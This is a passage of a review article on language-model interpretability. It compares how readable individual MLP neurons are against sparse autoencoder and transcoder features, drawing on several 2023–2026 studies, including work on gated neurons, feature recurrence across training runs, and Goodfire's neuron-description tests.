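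Liu and colleagues therefore built an agent, DAFI, that keeps three hypotheses about each feature: what triggers it, what effects it has, and how the two are connected. DAFI intervenes on the feature in text that activates it, measures the effects, and revises any hypothesis that the results contradict. If the connection is still unclear, it can change the test sentences or the intervention and try again. The researchers could not establish a connection for some features, such as the one that activates on "progress" and promotes "whilst". These features need separate descriptions of the trigger and the effect.

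## Whether learned features are easier to read than neurons

For description, a dictionary of learned features is worth training only if its features are easier to read than the language model's own neurons. For several years, most comparisons favoured the features. In the blind ratings of 2023, features did far better than neurons. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons using EleutherAI's pipeline, and the features scored much higher, even when they kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero.

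They needed that control because a neuron is rarely zero, while an SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens. Without it, a neuron's description would have to account for many weak activations that a sparse feature doesn't have.

Research revived the case for neurons in 2025. Ye and colleagues (2025), cited in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, treated neurons above a threshold as SAE features and matched learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons without a dictionary and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs. In some settings, the neuron circuits were as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from learned features.

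A small circuit has few units to describe, but those units may still be hard to describe. Arora and colleagues' result therefore removed one reason for preferring learned features without settling whether they are easier to read than neurons.

### Two activation conditions in one neuron

Part of the answer depends on what counts as a neuron. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which have two input weight vectors instead of one:

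g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = σ(g) × u

Here a is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector, w_down, by a and adds the result to the residual stream. σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, commonly SiLU. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. So g acts as a gate, and u determines the sign of a.

When g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u.

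A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways. When the gate is open, a is roughly g × u, and

g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

The neuron's activation is large and positive for inputs along w_gate + w_up, and large and negative for inputs along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. They are approximately perpendicular, so knowing which text makes a neuron strongly positive doesn't help predict which text makes it strongly negative. The effects also differ, since the neuron adds w_down when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative.

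Ranking passages by a neuron's absolute activation mixes the top examples for positive and negative activations, which can make the neuron seem polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead count each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and recommend that others do the same when comparing neurons with dictionaries.

Splitting by sign still doesn't give a neuron a natural activation condition, because one side or the other is above zero on nearly every token. The researchers therefore keep only the k strongest activations in a layer for each token, as a TopK transcoder does, and recommend a k of about 64. This gives each neuron an activation condition that a description can be tested against, but the condition depends on the k a researcher chooses.

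### Transcoder features that match neurons

Once neurons are in this form, we can check whether a transcoder has learned anything different. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder vector is close (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7) to one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder vector is similarly close to the same neuron's output vector. These features form a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders, so the category is not just a product of the cutoff, although the best cutoff for separating the cluster ranges from 0.6 to 0.9.

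In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the smallest tested, neuron features make up 5.9 percent of the dictionary but 57.9 percent of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 37.1 percent and 82.8 percent. The researchers say the dictionary share grows because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width.

The gap between the two shares affects how to interpret published scores. In the 1B model, neuron features are active, on average, about 22 times as often as other features. Evaluations usually sample features at random from the dictionary, so only about 1 in 17 features sampled from a model like this would be a neuron feature. The average description score would then mostly reflect features that are rarely active.

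The strength of a neuron's activation also predicts whether its neuron feature is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. But the features are active less often than their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the median ratio of a feature's activation frequency to its neuron's is 0.34. If a feature with that ratio is active only where its neuron is, even a perfect description of the feature would cover only about 34 percent of the neuron's activations. A typical neuron feature thus seems to be a neuron with most of its weaker activations removed, which alone could make it look easier to read.

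Some of these features are important to the model's computation. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the corresponding neuron features in three transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, they looked at eight transcoder features that each peak at a particular character position in a line of text, and seven each followed the activity of a single neuron.

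### Which features come back after retraining

Learned features differ from one training run to the next, a disadvantage neurons don't have. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair contained a close match for both its encoder vector and its decoder vector. The percentages in the middle two columns are calculated from their counts.

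| Features in dictionary | Features that recur | Share of these that are neuron features | Share of neuron features that recur | Neuron features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 12.8% |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every width, compared with about 9 percent of other features in the smallest dictionary and 1 percent in the largest. The definition of a neuron feature doesn't guarantee this recurrence, because two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the same neuron would typically have a similarity of only about 0.49 with each other, too low to count as a match. Most neuron features must therefore lie much closer to their neurons than the cutoff requires.

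The paper's abstract goes further and claims that only neuron features correspond stably to the MLP. But in the largest dictionary, slightly more than half of the recurring features are not neuron features. The researchers also acknowledge that JumpReLU transcoders have a substantial number of such features, which they did not study.

The headline figure does not hold for all transcoders. As the last column shows, neuron features account for at most a quarter of activations in the transcoders the researchers trained themselves, well short of the majority found in late layers of the public ones. Training choices greatly affect how closely features match neurons. When the researchers started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones, keeping the layer and width the same, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent.

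Features that don't match neurons may still be easy to describe. The doubt is whether they correspond to anything the MLP does. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. So most of the dictionary helps to reconstruct the MLP's output but says little about how that output would change. (The test covers only very small changes, and transcoder features might do better under larger interventions.)

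### Top examples and the full activation range

Whether transcoder features score better than neurons depends on which activations a test includes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two in the same layer of Gemma 3 4B using the sort eval, in which a judge decides which of two units a passage activates. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations. When the passages came from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores did. This is probably the fairest comparison available, since the model, layer and test were the same for both.

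It also fits the earlier results, because Paulo, Mallen and colleagues drew test passages from every part of the activation range, and neurons do worst when tested that way.

One case study suggests what happens at lower strengths. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. The transcoder has features for red, each of which combines two to four neurons. On tokens where one of these features is active, a neuron's activations form a clear cluster, separate from its unrelated activations. A dictionary can therefore pick out the part of a neuron's activity that coincides with activity in other neurons, which no threshold on a single neuron could do.

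Learned features showed their clearest advantage over neurons on specific phrases. On ordinary sparse probing tasks, neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders tested, except on tasks about bigrams (two-word phrases). The researchers therefore built a larger test from 1,500 bigrams. Neurons again seemed to do well, with a mean AUROC of 0.988. But in the passage that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was active on the target phrase for 75.6 percent of the bigrams, while the neuron was active on it for almost none.

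The two results are compatible because the phrases are rare. An AUROC of 0.988 means that, on average, an example of the phrase activates the neuron more strongly than 98.8 percent of other passages. In a corpus with a million other passages, about 12,000 would still activate it more strongly than the phrase does. A person reading the neuron's top examples would see only passages without the phrase, so they would not guess it.

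A layer with about 10,000 neurons has too few to give every common phrase its own neuron, but a transcoder with hundreds of thousands of features has plenty of room. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. It has far more neurons in each layer, and its neurons matched the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the phrases that transcoders pick out. This uncertainty hardly matters for searching text, but it matters a lot to someone who wants the feature to explain the model.

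Learned features also did better in a study that used the whole distribution of activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared several types of SAE with the neurons of the base models, Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, on five datasets. They measured how differently a unit behaves on different concepts with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the distributions of a unit's activations on two concepts, and M is their average, the distance is

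√( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

where KL measures how far one distribution diverges from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the unit behaves identically on both concepts and 1 if its activations never overlap. For a unit that is simply on or off, being on for half the examples of one concept and none of the other gives 0.56.

SAE features separated the concepts better than neurons did. Partly suppressing SAE features' activations also gave the researchers more precise control over a concept than partly suppressing neurons' activations. The finding supports the older view of neurons, but only within limits, because a unit can separate the concepts in a dataset perfectly and still activate on something the dataset leaves out. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the unit has only one trigger.

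### The argument that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project to describe GPT-2 XL's neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly. The 2023 project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata has since done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, in terms of "poles", where a pole is one sign (positive or negative) of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

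Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer architectures. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret after architectural changes intended to help deep layers learn, with no change in size or training data.

This directly challenges the idea that a network short of neurons has to pack unrelated properties together. Cammarata proposes instead that the neurons become coarser, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car where a larger network would have several neurons. Several properties still share a neuron, as the pigeonhole argument requires, but they are related. According to Africa's (2026) summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, layers that Cammarata restricted to very few neurons seemed to remain interpretable, and SAEs mostly found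 copies of existing neurons.

On this account, much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new triggers from old ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A description based only on the original trigger would miss the full phrase, and this would lower its recall as much as missing an unrelated trigger would.

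Unlike a description score, the 90 percent figure therefore estimates how many neuron poles have a main theme. Cammarata notes that it depends on what the person judging accepts as one theme and on how far down the activation range one looks. For example, strong activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* concern the ship, while weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons' strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures.

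### Descriptions tested on a mixture-of-experts model

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested neuron descriptions more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To check how much weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero on each forward pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

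This gives researchers a reason, which those using top examples in 2021 did not have, to concentrate on strong activations. Strong activations also cover much more text than a handful of top examples. In a model without a router, the top 3 percent of a neuron's activations would cover 30 times as many tokens as a sparse feature active on 0.1 percent of the text. A description of a neuron's strong activations can therefore have more text to account for than a description of all the activations of a typical SAE feature.

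Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons it affects, and grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. One exception is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. Grouping by circuit resembles what CircuitLens does for transcoder features, and it can show that apparently unrelated texts activate a neuron for the same reason. It can also group quite different triggers into one mode if they act through the same circuit, which hides the variety among them.

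Agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which researchers tested in three ways. In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Earlier tests of SAE features showed that random text is easy to reject, so this result is weak evidence of precision in ordinary use. If a neuron were strongly active in 3 percent of passages, and the judge misclassified 5 percent of both active and inactive passages, only 37 percent of its predicted activations would be correct.

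The simulation test is more demanding. A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values, much as Bills and colleagues had done in ablation scoring. The result is a recovered share:

recovered share = (loss with neuron off − loss with simulation) / (loss with neuron off − lowest restorable loss)

If switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible restoration would undo 0.008 of that, a simulation that undid 0.006 would score 75 percent. Goodfire's simulations recovered 73 percent in the high-activation range. This test is much more informative than detection, because the simulator has to get the strength and position of the activations right where the model depends on them. The test did not cover weaker activations.

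For input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text. The neurons activated more strongly on this text than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore contain information about what activates each neuron, not just about the passages in the corpus. But a description that names only one of a neuron's several triggers could still pass this test, as it could in the generative tests of SAE features.

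These three results show that agents can describe neurons well enough to predict their strong activations, a large advance on 2023. They don't show whether the same agents would have described transcoder features better, because none of them includes a dictionary's score on the same model and passages.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

Readable units are less useful if a model uses too many at once for a person to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number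 rose in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, but by very different amounts, such as about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite.

Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router selects, the Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that one intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, it found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. With all the neurons ranked together, 12 percent was enough.

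This objection undermines the hope that a person could read everything a large model is doing at a token, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to read. Explaining one behaviour also doesn't require 286,000 descriptions. Arora and colleagues' circuits were sparse because they included only the neurons relevant to a particular output.

The router can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, the top examples for a neuron in that expert that activates on "party" would all concern parties to a contract. The neuron might respond just as strongly to birthday parties, but it never receives that text. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked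 almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. The post doesn't include this check for the Qwen model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

This need not count against the neurons if the goal is to predict when they activate. The router is part of the model, so "active on parties to a contract" would be a correct description. But the condition is narrow partly because of the router, so the result may not hold for neurons in dense models.

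### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Other evidence in favour of neurons comes from what they add to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, Anthropic's technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

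One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model's output toward "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, because that includes text about both computer security and the Bible, but it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases.

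Neurons are bound to look simpler when judged by their outputs than by the texts that activate them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its direct effect can vary between contexts only in size and sign, while nothing limits the variety of texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent figure is evidence about whether that vector combines unrelated concepts, not an estimate of how many neurons have unrelated triggers. Learned features also have fixed decoder vectors, so the same reasoning applies to them. The feature that promotes words about reputation is a similar case.

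Knowing the output can still help to find the trigger. Cammarata reports that the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated jobs" are often places where "boat" comes next. An automated tool missed this because it used only the earlier text. "Active where the next word is likely to be John" is a valid activation condition, but a description based only on the preceding words is unlikely to include it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text without using labelled examples. This task depends on what activates each neuron. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers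 trained on labelled examples.

That is good evidence that the available information about a neuron can be accurate enough to use. But the neurons were picked for the task, so the result applies to the best candidates among a model's neurons, not to a typical one. Dugan and colleagues likewise kept only well-described SAE features for their detector of AI-written text. Neither study shows whether neurons or SAE features would do better at either task.

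### Early layers, late layers and unusual text

Transcoder features match neurons mostly in later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from these neuron features rises from near zero in the early layers to more than half by the middle of the model. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested but one, and at most 33 percent in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic and that transcoders may have an advantage there.

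In the 2023 results for GPT-2 XL, by contrast, descriptions of neurons got worse with depth. The models differ in age and design, but the results may also disagree because OpenAI scored descriptions of what activates a neuron, not of its effects. Liu and Deng found that SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B tend to have clear input tokens only in early layers and clear output tokens only in late ones. The "John" neuron is in layer 28 of that model's 32 layers. If neurons follow the same pattern, late ones could be easy to read by what they add but hard to read by what activates them. A close match with a transcoder feature would not show that a neuron is easy to read, since the feature may be just as hard to describe.

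Another objection is that the neurons may be easy to interpret only on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most valuable in situations nobody has examined, and asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used. testingthewaters proposes testing on text where a neuron's usual theme might no longer explain its activations: patterns the model must learn from the prompt, random words, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely.

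The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such text. But the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied seemed to change meaning from one ordinary dataset to another. In Goodfire's synthesis test, some inputs activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens, so even a very large corpus evidently misses part of a neuron's range.

The choice of text affects learned features in two ways. It determines which passages an explainer receives, as it does for neurons, and it also determines which features the dictionary learns. If the dictionary's training data lacked a kind of text, there may be no feature for it, and the features that do activate may have little to do with what the model is computing. A neuron's description can also be wrong on unfamiliar text, but the neuron is still part of the model's computation.
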